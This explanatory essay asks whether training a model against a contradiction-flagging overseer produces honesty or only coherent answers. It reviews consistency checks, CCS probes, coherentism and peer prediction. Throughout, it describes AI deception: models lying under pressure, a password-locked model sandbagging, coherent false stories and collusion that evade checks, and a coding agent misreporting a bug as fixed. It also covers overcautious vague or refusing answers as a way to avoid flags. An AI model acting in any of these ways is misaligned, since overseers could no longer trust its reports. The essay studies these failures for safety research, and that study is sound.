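# Training a model against an overseer that flags contradictions: honesty or only coherent answers?

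## The training setup, and what honesty means in it

A language model learns to produce text by predicting it, and developers then train it further to give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. Neither step ensures that the answers match what the model believes. Some proposals add a second model, the overseer, which reads several of the first model's answers and flags those that contradict one another. Each flag lowers the first model's training score by an amount called the contradiction penalty. It is still unsettled whether this training leads a model to say what it believes or only to keep its answers consistent.

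The idea attracts people mainly because it needs no answer key. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* that honesty matters most where nobody can check it, such as when a model may have knowledge that no human has, or private knowledge of its own goals. Developers can't reward right answers to questions they can't answer themselves, but they can often notice when two answers can't both be right.

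Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a testing method on that observation. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since a team has to survive it to win the cup. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and a reader can tell this without having a view on Argentina's chances. The same kind of check exposed errors in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. In some positions, its estimate of the winning chances moved by as much as 69% after the researchers rotated or mirrored the board, which changes nothing in the game. Only 0.09% of 200,000 positions without pawns showed a difference above 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a third test, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo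 made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it switched from refusing bail to granting it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

Fluri and colleagues used their checks to test finished models. A contradiction penalty moves the check into training.

### How a flag becomes a lower reward

Training begins with a group of related questions. They may be rewordings of one question, or they may ask about a claim and either something that follows from it or the reasons for it. The model answers each question in a separate context, meaning a fresh conversation without its other answers, because a model that could see an earlier answer could simply repeat it or argue for it.

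The forum post *Automating Consistency*, an early, informal version of the idea, starts from that habit of defending errors. It proposes asking a model for true statements and for further statements that support them. The trainer then removes the conversation and asks the same model whether each supporting statement is true, and whether it would support the original claim if it were. If the model answers "no" to either question, the trainer strongly penalizes the original output. The trainer then repeats the procedure on the supporting statements, which extends the checks down a tree of reasons.

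With an overseer, another model reads the answers side by side and counts the pairs that contradict each other. The reward for the group is then

R = T − λF

where T is the task score, F is the number of flags, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the developers choose. The task score covers whatever else they want from the model, such as helpful and specific answers. It can also reward verified answers, those whose truth the trainers can check directly.

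For example, a model might answer five wordings of one question, with T = 3 and λ = 0.5. If four answers agree and the fifth contradicts all of them, the overseer flags four pairs and the reward falls from 3 to 1. If all five agree, the reward stays at 3 whether they are all true or all false, unless T includes a check on truth.

In reinforcement learning, as *Truthful AI* (2021) describes it, a model answers a prompt, sometimes trying an answer other than the one that seems best, and receives a reward for its answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. With R as the reward, training makes unflagged answers more likely, whatever process inside the model produced them.

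Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) state the proposal much more fully in *Position*, a conference paper that makes the case for training language models to agree with themselves. They argue that many faults go unnoticed when trainers score each answer alone. One of their examples is sycophancy, or agreeing with the user against the facts or the model's own belief. Each reply can look reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone compares replies to users with different opinions. Their objective adds a consistency term with weight λ to the ordinary training goal. The term is 0 when the answers are consistent and −1 when they are not, so maximizing the objective amounts to the subtraction above. They expect this to be practical because a language model can judge consistency, often with no source of correct answers, and because judging whether two answers agree is easier than producing consistent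 answers from scratch. Their subject is wider than honesty, and they concede in an appendix that consistent behaviour does not guarantee honesty by itself.

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a similar setup to train language models to play a counselling patient, a student and a chat partner. A separate model judged the dialogue line by line. One of its measures compared each new line with every earlier one and scored it 0 if they clashed and 1 if they agreed. Training on scores of this kind, without human labels, cut inconsistency by more than 55%. So the method works, at least within a single conversation. But the models were judged against an assigned role. A simulated patient who reports low mood in every line is coherent, but the reports can't be true because there is no real patient.

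The overseer is also a language model, and its verdicts can depend on how the material is presented. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 scenarios and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges were more lenient when they saw all the rules at once than when they saw each rule alone, and their overall verdicts conflicted with their rule-by-rule verdicts on roughly 40% to 80% of scenarios. Training can reduce the conflict, but Liao and colleagues consider it equally valid to train either kind of verdict to match the other, so the resulting agreement does not show which verdict was right. An overseer with a similar weakness might flag a pair of answers in a short batch and pass the same pair in a long one.

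### Accuracy, honesty and consistency

An answer is accurate if it agrees with the facts, and honest if it agrees with what the model believes. A model's answers are consistent, or coherent, if they agree with one another, whether or not they are true. Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Australia in two different wordings. The right answer is Canberra.

| The model believes | First answer | Second answer | Outcome |
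|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | Consistent, but neither accurate nor honest |
| Sydney in one context, Melbourne in the other | Sydney | Melbourne | Honest, but neither accurate nor consistent |
| Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | The first answer is accurate, but it is not honest and it conflicts with the second |

A set of accurate answers is always consistent, because truths do not contradict one another, but a consistent set can still include inaccurate answers.

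In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) scored accuracy and honesty separately and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Many leading models that did well on truthfulness tests still lied under pressure.

Tying honesty to belief fits a common philosophical account of assertion. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example of the philosopher G. E. Moore's paradox: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert the whole, because asserting something means vouching that one believes it. The oddness disappears if the speaker is only reading the words aloud. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 language models and found that they largely recognize both points. However, the models' reasoning suggested that they were applying a remembered rule about the paradox rather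 than working out what the speaker believed. A model may therefore know the norm that links assertion to belief without following it in its own answers. Some philosophers question whether a language model can assert anything.

### What it means for a model to believe something

The definition of honesty requires a model to have beliefs, and researchers disagree about whether models do. For most of the argument, "belief" can simply mean information that the model holds and uses, as shown by its behaviour, its internal activity or the answers it gives when not under pressure.

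Wang and colleagues, who define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, offer evidence of this sort. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly named a tool for capturing WiFi credentials when the question was neutral, but chose a wrong answer when the user spoke of stealing a neighbour's password. The correct answer suggests that the model had the information all along. In another test, a model obeyed instructions written in a simple cipher while denying that it knew of any, which shows that it could read them.

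Wang and colleagues also trained a model to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password. They concede that its wrong answers without the password are less obviously lies, since the model might believe them, or its beliefs might change with the context.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the more basic doubt that a model's internal states could represent the world without being beliefs. It argues that a belief is defective if it is false, and that not every representation is held to that standard. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like internal representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity (it works the same way across subjects) and use (the model's behaviour depends on it). Coherence is only one of the four, and they cite experiments in which a single criterion failed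 to identify beliefs.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a looser behavioural test, close to one by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently asserts it when asked directly. This test is awkward for studying contradiction penalties because the training rewards the same consistency. A model that had learned to repeat one false story in every context would count as believing the story, and therefore as honest. Evidence of belief has to come from something other than the answers the penalty has shaped.

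The best recent support for describing language models as having beliefs comes from predicting their answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 prompts per case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some prompts and used it to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder add that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

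Even if a model has beliefs, they may change from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and state a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers depended on the reasoning that preceded them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a stronger shift. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself.

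This matters because the penalty is designed to apply across separate contexts. The overseer may flag two answers that were each honest in their own context. The penalty then pushes the model to settle on one answer, which it could do by forming a more stable belief or by only changing what it reports.

### Four results that training could have

Proponents hope this training will make the model honest, meaning that it reports what it believes in every context. Its answers would then agree because they all come from the same beliefs. Some answers might still be false, since an honest model can be mistaken.

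A model can avoid the penalty just as well by giving coherent false answers, which are consistent across contexts but differ from what it believes. The model need not plan to deceive anyone. A human simulator, for instance, gives the answer that a human evaluator would reach from the visible evidence, even when the model has information that supports a different answer.

Vague answers and refusals are an easier way to avoid flags. "It depends" contradicts very little, and a refusal makes no claim that another answer could contradict. Pres and colleagues warn that training may make a model overcautious in this way, and one of their remedies is to also reward helpfulness and specificity. T represents that reward in the formula. If a specific answer scores one point more on T than a vague one, and λ is 0.5, the specific answer earns a higher total reward only if it draws fewer than two extra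 flags on average. A larger λ, or an overseer that flags more readily, favours vague answers and refusals.

The model may also fit its answers to the overseer's opinions, because F counts what the overseer considers contradictions. Suppose an overseer wrongly believes that every mushroom with white gills is poisonous. The model says in one context that oyster mushrooms have white gills, and in another that they are safe to eat. Both statements are true, but the overseer flags the pair. The model can avoid the penalty by denying one of the facts, so training pushes it towards the overseer's mistake. A single model might also show a mix of these results, for example by being honest about arithmetic, evasive about its own goals and deferential to the overseer on mushrooms.

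## What contradiction checks leave undecided

All sets of answers that pass the overseer's checks escape the penalty equally, and even a case with three questions leaves many such sets.

### Three questions for a coding agent

Suppose developers ask a coding agent to repair a bug. Afterwards they put three yes-or-no questions to it, each in a separate context:

- A: Is the bug fixed?
- B: Do the tests cover the bug?
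- C: Do the tests pass?

The overseer applies one check: if the tests cover the bug, they pass exactly when the bug is fixed. The bug is still there, the tests don't cover it, and they all pass. An honest agent that knows this answers no when asked whether the bug is fixed, no when asked whether the tests cover it, and yes when asked whether they pass.

| A: fixed? | B: covered? | C: pass? | Result of the check | Once C is known to be true | Once B is also known to be false |
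|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes | Remains ("all is well") | Out |
| Yes | Yes | No | Flagged | | |
| Yes | No | Yes | Passes | Remains | Remains |
| Yes | No | No | Passes | Out | |
| No | Yes | Yes | Flagged | | |
| No | Yes | No | Passes | Out | |
| No | No | Yes | Passes | Remains (the truth) | Remains |
| No | No | No | Passes | Out | |

The check removes only two of the eight possible sets, because it applies only when the agent claims that the tests cover the bug. The developers can then run the tests, see them pass, and reward "yes" to C because they have verified it. That leaves three sets, including the truth and a report that all is well. If the people who rate the agent's work prefer good news, the task score will favour that report.

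A developer who reads the test files will find that the tests never run the faulty code, so B is false. This rules out the report that all is well but leaves A undecided, because the agent can still claim to have fixed the bug while admitting that the tests are poor. Learning that B is false also removes the only link between A and anything the developers can observe, since the check ties A to the tests only when the tests cover the bug.

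Asking about A in other words would leave as many surviving sets as before. The developers could add the question "Is the bug still there?" and require the opposite of the answer to A. This would catch an agent that changes its answer between contexts, but each surviving set extends to the new question in exactly one way. A new question can rule out sets when it connects A to something the developers can find out. They could ask whether the program still crashes on the input from the original bug report, and require the agent to say that the bug is fixed exactly when it says that the crash is gone. They run the program, it crashes, and only the true set is left.

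That last check rests on an assumption about the world, that the bug has only one trigger. If it has a second, the overseer could flag two true answers as contradictory, as in the mushroom example.

A sound check rules out only answers that could not all be true together. Answers that pass every sound check could still be false, and the checks alone give no reason to prefer true answers to other consistent ones. Verified answers supply that reason, and checks can extend their effect to questions that nobody can verify directly. Even then, the training rewards accuracy, not honesty. An agent that sincerely but wrongly believed it had fixed a bug would lose reward for its mistake, and an agent that knew it hadn't fixed the bug and lied would lose no more.

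### A probe trained only to be consistent

One consistency-based method is simple enough that researchers can prove what it leaves undecided. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The training uses no right answers and requires only that the probe's estimates be consistent with one another.

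CCS starts from a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and attaches each answer in turn, which gives two statements. The model processes both, and the researchers record its internal activity for each. They subtract the average for all "yes" statements from the first record and the average for all "no" statements from the second, so that the probe does not simply learn to spot the final word. The probe then assigns a probability of truth to each statement, p⁺ to the "yes" version and p⁻ to the "no" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average over all questions of

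L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. The loss is 0.01 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

The loss is also 0.01 when p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.9. Swapping the two probabilities changes neither term, so a probe that gets every answer wrong has the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues recognized this, and in their tests they used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers. They also proposed an extra check that doesn't require them, based on the fact that truth and falsehood behave differently under "and". If two statements land in opposite groups, one is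 true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false. If the model can also judge combined statements, the group that this claim lands in is the group of falsehoods.

CCS was designed in the hope that few features inside a model other than truth would satisfy such requirements. In the first tests, across ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt that opened with absurd answers to other questions cut the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy held steady at 83.8%. Burns and colleagues stated their assumption that the model can judge the statement and does so while reading it. They had not tried the probe on a model that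 was lying.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out knowledge. For any rule h that gives each question a 0 or a 1, such as 1 if the question contains an even number of letters, a probe can set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is 0, so the letter-counting probe reaches the lowest possible loss. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such labellings, all with the same loss. In the coding example, a check on negations alone would likewise pass all eight sets.

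A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Wherever a probe and some other rule give different verdicts, replacing both of the probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value produces a new probe that follows the other rule and has the same loss. The proof uses a slightly corrected loss because the original formula favours low probabilities.

Both theorems show that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues stress that training need not find them. A CCS probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activity and maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so it can track only features that appear in a suitable form. The number of letters in a question may not be one of them. The feature a probe finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimization method, and it could be knowledge. The theorems imply that this isn't guaranteed, so experiments are needed to show what probes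 find in practice.

In the first of these, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. They trained 50 probes on the activity of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, varying only the random starting point. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, and a substantial number of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes mostly predicted her opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt left out her view of the item being classified but included examples of her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes then matched her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics.

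Farquhar and colleagues caution that, in the case with the stated opinion, the probe may have detected only that the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer, which would require no representation of Alice's beliefs. They also found that a standard statistical technique with no consistency requirement made much the same predictions as CCS. Both the early success and the later failures may therefore be due more to whichever feature stood out most in the model's activity than to the consistency loss. This limits what the experiments can show about consistency as a training goal, although the theorems still hold.

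Defenders of the approach can answer that better checks would exclude "Banana". Burns had suggested that only a few features would pass and that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet, and a person's beliefs obey most of the same logic as knowledge does. If Alice thinks that one statement is true and another false, she will also deny that both are true, so the test with "and" cannot separate her beliefs from the model's. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as a conjecture about future methods, but it applies equally to an overseer, since adding checks does little to catch a carefully worked-out false account.

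The theorems leave open what the search tends to find, and two later papers have tried to make it find truth more often. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from the finding that the most prominent remaining feature need not be knowledge, and changes how the method normalizes the model's activity to weaken distracting features. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) redefines consistency in relative terms, which turns the search into a linear algebra problem. It also confirms that models encode truth together with polarity, meaning whether a sentence affirms or denies something. A third paper, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), measures whether a probe's verdicts stay coherent when a statement is turned into its opposite.

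*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the difficulty persists. The study applied CCS and several newer methods to Meta's Llama 3.1 models. One dataset contained political claims labelled separately for factual correctness and political leaning, with no relation between the two labels. The prompt asked about correctness, but most methods sorted the claims by leaning. No method did reliably well on all the challenges. A shorter account of the same work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports a test on political questions that had no factual answer. One method, which repeatedly fed a model's labels back to it as examples, ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. Such failures can go unnoticed because people use these methods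 when they have no answers to compare with. The study did not test richer consistency requirements than those in CCS and the relabelling method, so it leaves open whether more demanding checks would do better.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

Philosophers have long argued over a similar question. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how it fits with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out the standard reply, known as the isolation objection: if coherence is only a relation among beliefs, it is hard to see why it should be a guide to anything outside them. A related objection is that any coherent system could have equally coherent alternatives that contradict it. The three sets of answers left after the developers ran the tests are a small example. Most of the influential coherentists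 have responded by giving special standing to some beliefs close to experience, such as observations, and verified answers have that standing in training.

Still, a jury is right to be impressed when several witnesses who have never met tell the same story. A witness can be wrong in many ways, so false stories seldom match by accident. As the philosopher C. I. Lewis wrote in 1946, "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely".

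Suppose five witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. All five say yes. If "yes" is true, the chance of this is 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. If it is false, all five must be wrong, and the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. The first figure is about 69 times the second, so the probability that "yes" is true rises from 50% to about 98.6%.

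Now suppose that the first witness answers alone and the other four repeat the answer. All five will agree whether the answer is right or wrong. The chance of five yeses is 0.7 if "yes" is true and 0.3 if it is false, so the probability of truth is 70%, the same as with one witness. Even a small chance of copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. If there is a 10% chance that the four copied and a 90% chance that all five were independent, their agreement brings the probability to about 87%.

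Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. In Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), a crime has ten suspects, each initially 10% likely to be guilty. Suppose witnesses name the guilty suspect 70% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. One witness who names Smith raises the probability of Smith's guilt to 70%, and a second independent one raises it to 98%. For the same reason, agreement among a model's specific answers could in principle be stronger evidence than agreement among its yes-or-no answers.

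Each witness must also have some initial credibility. Lewis accepted this, but Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independent agreement could create credibility where there was none. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that it cannot, given the usual definitions. Witnesses are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report gives no further clue to another's. If one report doesn't change the probability of the claim, two matching reports don't change it either. In the example, five agreeing witnesses who are each right half the time leave the probability at 50%, and five who are each right only 30% of the time lower it to 1.4%. So on a question where a model usually repeats a popular misconception, agreement among its answers is evidence for the wrong conclusion. Michael Huemer, who had published an early proof against BonJour, later rejected the definitions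 behind such proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the proofs as well established but notes that some philosophers think probability theory is the wrong framework for the question.

Philosophers have proposed several formulas that score how coherent a set of claims is, using only the probabilities of the claims. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no such formula can guarantee that the set with the higher score is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are equally reliable and independent. They found pairs of three-claim sets in which one set is more probable when the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other is more probable when they are more reliable. A formula that uses only the claims ranks the two sets the same way in both cases, so its ranking is wrong in at least one. Olsson reached a similar conclusion in 2005 with just two witnesses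 who make the same claim. He showed that for any formula whose score varies in that situation, there is a level of reliability at which the higher score goes with the lower probability of truth.

Tomoji Shogenji's formula measures the coherence of a set of claims by dividing the probability that they are all true by the product of their separate probabilities. For two identical claims, the score is 1 divided by the claim's starting probability, so agreement on a surprising claim scores higher. If two independent witnesses, each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, agree on a claim that starts at 50%, the score is 2 and their agreement raises the claim's probability to about 84%. If the claim starts at 10%, the score is 10, but the probability reaches only about 38%.

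These theorems rule out a guarantee, but a weaker connection between coherence and probability may survive. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, higher coherence goes with higher probability in most cases. Others dispute what the proofs hold fixed when comparing sets of statements. The results also concern degrees of coherence. Flagging only outright contradictions is easier to justify, because a contradiction shows that at least one answer is false. Problems arise when developers treat the absence of flags as a sign of truth, or reward a model for how coherent its account is.

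Training weakens that reading further. The 98.6% figure came from comparing how often five answers would match if the claim were true with how often they would match if it were false. A contradiction penalty raises both chances, since it rewards agreement in either case. Suppose training succeeds completely, so the five answers always match, and each is still right 70% of the time. The two chances are now 0.7 and 0.3, as they were when four witnesses copied the first, and the agreement of five answers is no stronger evidence than one answer. Lewis's argument depended on truth being the only likely explanation for the agreement, and training for agreement provides another.

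Training could still make each answer more accurate, for instance if telling the truth is the easiest way to stay consistent. But developers would have to measure accuracy in some way other than checking for contradictions. They would also need separate evidence of honesty, because agreement between reports is a sign of honesty only if dishonest reports would probably have contradicted each other, and the penalty removes those contradictions.

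### Paying people to agree

Economists have studied rewards for agreement among people who rate products, papers or sellers when nobody can check the ratings against the facts. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) devised a scheme called peer prediction. Each rater reports only an impression. The system uses it to forecast another rater's report, then pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. They proved that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by reporting differently while everyone else stays honest.

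Suppose two reviewers rate films, half of all films are good, and each reviewer's private impression is right 70% of the time. A reviewer who liked a film should expect the other to have liked it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If the reviewers earn one point whenever their reports match, a reviewer with an honest colleague earns 0.58 points on average by being honest and 0.42 by lying, so honesty is the best response to an honest colleague. But two reviewers who call every film good without watching any earn the full point each time, so neither has a reason to stop.

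The more careful payment rule of Miller and colleagues does not remove this possibility. Under one common scoring rule, the payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other reviewer's actual report. Two honest reviewers then average −0.68, while two who always say "good" do better, averaging −0.54. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a study of language-model agents that help with economic theory, describes multiple equilibria as a known weakness of peer prediction. It also reports a different failure, in a peer-prediction scheme that one of the agent systems proposed for eliciting honest grades. The scheme scored each grade against a quantity that had been made independent of the grader's own impression, so reporting the same grade every time did at least as well as being honest. The system's internal reviewer rejected it. Peer prediction needs the raters' impressions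 to be connected through the thing they are rating. The witness calculation relies on the same connection and also assumes that it is the only one.

One response is to stop rewarding answers for being popular. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method that also asks people to predict how everyone else will answer, and gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. An answer chosen by 30% of people can outscore one chosen by 70% if the group expected 20% and 80%. People who believe they are in the minority then have no reason to hide their view. A contradiction penalty has no comparable reward for a model that gives an unusual but honest answer in one context, even if that answer is right.

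Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted another variant to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is. The expert then sees a second model's answer and estimates again. The second model's score is

log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer)

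so it earns points only for making the other answer easier to predict. If everyone always says "good", an expert who has noticed this already predicts the answer with certainty, and the score is zero. The table applies the three payments to the film reviewers, with an expert who knows how they behave when both follow the same strategy.

| Reviewers' behaviour | One point per match | Peer prediction of Miller and colleagues | Score of Qiu and colleagues |
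|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.58 | −0.68 | 0.013 |
| One lies, the other is honest (payment to the liar) | 0.42 | −0.73 | −0.039 |
| Both always say "good" | 1.00 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of their impression | 0.58 | −0.68 | 0.013 |

With the last payment, honest reviewers earn more than reviewers who always say "good". Qiu and colleagues cite a general theorem that if the participants and experts start from the same probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays more. Another equilibrium can pay the same, however. Two reviewers who both reverse their impressions are as informative as honest ones to an expert who knows about the reversal, so this payment has the same symmetry between truth and falsehood as CCS. The theorem also requires the experts' estimates to fit what the participants do. If the expert kept expecting honest reviews, two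 reviewers who always said "good" would earn 0.148 each, more than ten times the honest score.

Qiu and colleagues then relaxed the assumption of shared starting probabilities. They proved that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when the pool of participants and experts is large and its members' views come from the same population.

Peer prediction gave promising results in a training experiment. The researchers first trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, and had an expert model with only 135 million parameters score the answers using peer prediction. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy, without the model being given the correct answers. Asking a language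 model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, such a judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded 100 times.

These results are the best evidence that a reward based on how answers relate to one another can favour true answers over deceptive ones. But only one of the four copies had instructions to deceive, so a deceptive answer was usually compared with several ordinary ones. Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems cover deception by a single participant but not collusion, which they regard as an unsolved problem.

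*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) also scores models against their peers, and its proofs assume that the models' reports are independent once the truth is given. It justifies this assumption by saying that the models run separately. Running them separately stops one model from reading another's answer, but copies of one model have the same parameters and training data, so they can still make the same mistakes.

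An overseer that penalizes contradictions compares only answers from the model being trained, so there is no honest majority for a deceptive answer to stand out against. Human raters who wanted to settle on a false story would have to find one another and keep to their agreement. A single model can tell a consistent false story without any such agreement, because a change to its parameters can alter its answers in all contexts at once.

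## The argument that truth is the easiest way to stay consistent

People who favour a contradiction penalty can accept that it doesn't guarantee honesty and still expect it to work, because training doesn't choose at random among the policies that avoid flags. (A policy is a model's overall way of choosing its answers.) Their best argument runs as follows:

1. True answers pass every sound check.
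2. A false story has to survive checks that the model cannot foresee.
3. The more checks there are, the more it costs to keep a false story consistent.
4. Training tends to find the cheaper policy.
5. Once a model has learned to be honest on verified questions, honesty on the remaining questions becomes cheaper still.

If all five premises hold, a model trained under enough checks should tend to tell the truth. But a true answer is honest only if the model believes it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable model with enough information to guess correctly is honest exactly when its answers are true.

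### Christiano's proposed experiment

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to test much of this argument in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). He imagined a model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Trainers who read only English want it to answer questions, in English, about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar against a textbook and its answers about word meanings against a dictionary. They cannot check its answers about tone, such as whether the speaker sounds angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word, but its answers may not reflect what it has learned.

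| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick marks something that training has selected for. Christiano began with a grid that had only the top and bottom rows, and asked whether training for the five ticks would also produce accurate answers about tone, without selecting for them directly. He guessed that it wouldn't.

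He thought success much more likely with the middle row added. Trainers who can't tell whether an answer about tone is right can still recognize the kind of answer they want. If they ask whether the author is angry or sad, they can see that "'en colère' means 'angry'" doesn't address the question, while "the word 'fin' suggests sadness" is at least an attempt to answer it. They can therefore reward plausible answers about tone alongside accurate answers about grammar and definitions.

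Consistency checks would make the plausibility requirement stricter. Trainers could compare the tone the model reports with the sentence's literal meaning, or ask about the same construction in several contexts and see whether the descriptions agree. Christiano expected such checks to leave models that are "either telling the truth or bullshitting very convincingly". Because these models must already tell the truth about grammar and definitions, he found it plausible that telling the truth about everything would be the easiest policy to learn.

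Bilingual speakers could then grade the answers about tone, which the trainers had deliberately left unchecked. Christiano wanted only three to five categories, because he thought the real problem would involve a few large jumps. People answer some questions quickly, some with careful thought, some only after very thorough analysis, and some they never get right. A model's honesty would have to generalize to that last group.

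He worried mainly that the design might make honesty too easy. GPT-3's training text includes many honest explanations of French and few convincing fake ones, so a success with French might not extend to subjects that no human understands. He suggested a later test on a program that plays the video game StarCraft and has never read about it. He also expected smarter systems eventually to tell people what they want to hear, as a human simulator does, though he didn't expect this of GPT-3. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

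### The exchange between Christiano and Uesato

The researcher Jonathan Uesato challenged the proposal in comments below the post, collected in *All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*. He put the chance of a negative result at over 80%, though he said this depended heavily on what counted as negative. He expected the model to answer many questions about tone correctly, and many people to find this impressive. He also expected it to give more plausible wrong answers than a model trained directly on tone, and thought it would be irresponsible to rely on such a model for important decisions. Christiano himself wanted any method meant to keep working as systems improved to produce answers that reflect everything the system knows.

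Uesato's central objection was that researchers already know optimizing for plausible answers produces answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct. Adding plausibility to the training might reduce the number of errors, but the remaining ones would be harder to spot.

Christiano replied that stricter checks rule out more of the many bad policies for answering questions, until perhaps only isolated points in the space of policies are left, with honesty among them. Training then has to find honesty in a much smaller set, and it may be the easiest policy there to learn. He called the literal picture too optimistic, but he thought that looking fully coherent takes so much work that few policies would manage it.

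Uesato did not accept that the surviving policies would be isolated. He thought checks remove some dimensions of the space but leave honest behaviour badly underdefined, because policies at every level of accuracy can pass, from completely honest to "coherent-but-often-inaccurate". Christiano asked what a coherent but often inaccurate policy would be, since a model can't be coherent without largely understanding what the words in the questions mean to people.

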